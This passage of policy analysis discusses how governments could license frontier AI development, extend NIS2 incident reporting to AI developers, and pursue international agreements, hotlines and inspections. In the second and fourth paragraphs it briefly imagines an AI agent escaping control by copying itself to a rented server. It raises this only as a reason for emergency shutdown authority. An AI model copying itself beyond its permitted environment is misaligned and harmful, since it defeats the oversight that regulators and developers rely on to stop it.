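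The authority to stop AI development would be new almost everywhere. In Europe, the AI Office is the obvious candidate because it already has the model reports, but it is part of the European Commission, which also wants Europe to catch up in AI. The United States has no comparable body. A licence could be required only of the handful of companies at the frontier, and only at a few points, such as the start of a very large training run and the first wide internal use of the finished model. Bengio and colleagues would exempt small models and low-risk academic research. That would limit the harm to competition, though any licence gives its holders a reason to keep newcomers out.

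For emergencies, Europe could build on its general cybersecurity law, the NIS2 Directive. Cloud companies and other essential businesses must already send national response teams an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident. Governments could extend this duty to frontier AI developers and train the response teams to deal with AI agents. If an agent copied itself to a rented server, someone would need the authority to make the hosting company switch that server off at any hour. AI regulators who work through letters and requests for information are badly suited to such emergencies.

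Agreement between states has the fewest existing rules to build on. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty was the first binding treaty on AI, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and leaves out national defence. Altman asked the UN Security Council in September 2026 for shared standards on frontier AI, and Amodei wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports. China may see little reason to accept limits from a country that is trying to slow its progress.

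The hotline is a modest start, since each government could warn the other that an agent had escaped. A limit on development would also require inspections. Governments can find the largest data centres by their power supply, but they would have to let foreign inspectors check what the computers inside are doing, and no agreement yet gives anyone that right.
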